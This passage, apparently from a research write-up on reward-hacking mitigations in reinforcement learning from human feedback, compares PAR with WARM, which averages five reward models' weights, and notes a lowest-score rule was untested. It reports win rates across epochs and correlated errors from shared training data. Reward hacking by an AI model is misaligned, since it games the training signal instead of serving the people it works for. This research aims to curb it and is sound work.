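The PAR experiments didn't include the lowest-score rule. The nearest comparison is with WARM, which averages the weights of five reward models into one. WARM did far better than the plain reward after one epoch but worse than PAR, and its win rate fell during the second epoch. All five models were trained on the same dataset, so they probably shared many of their errors.
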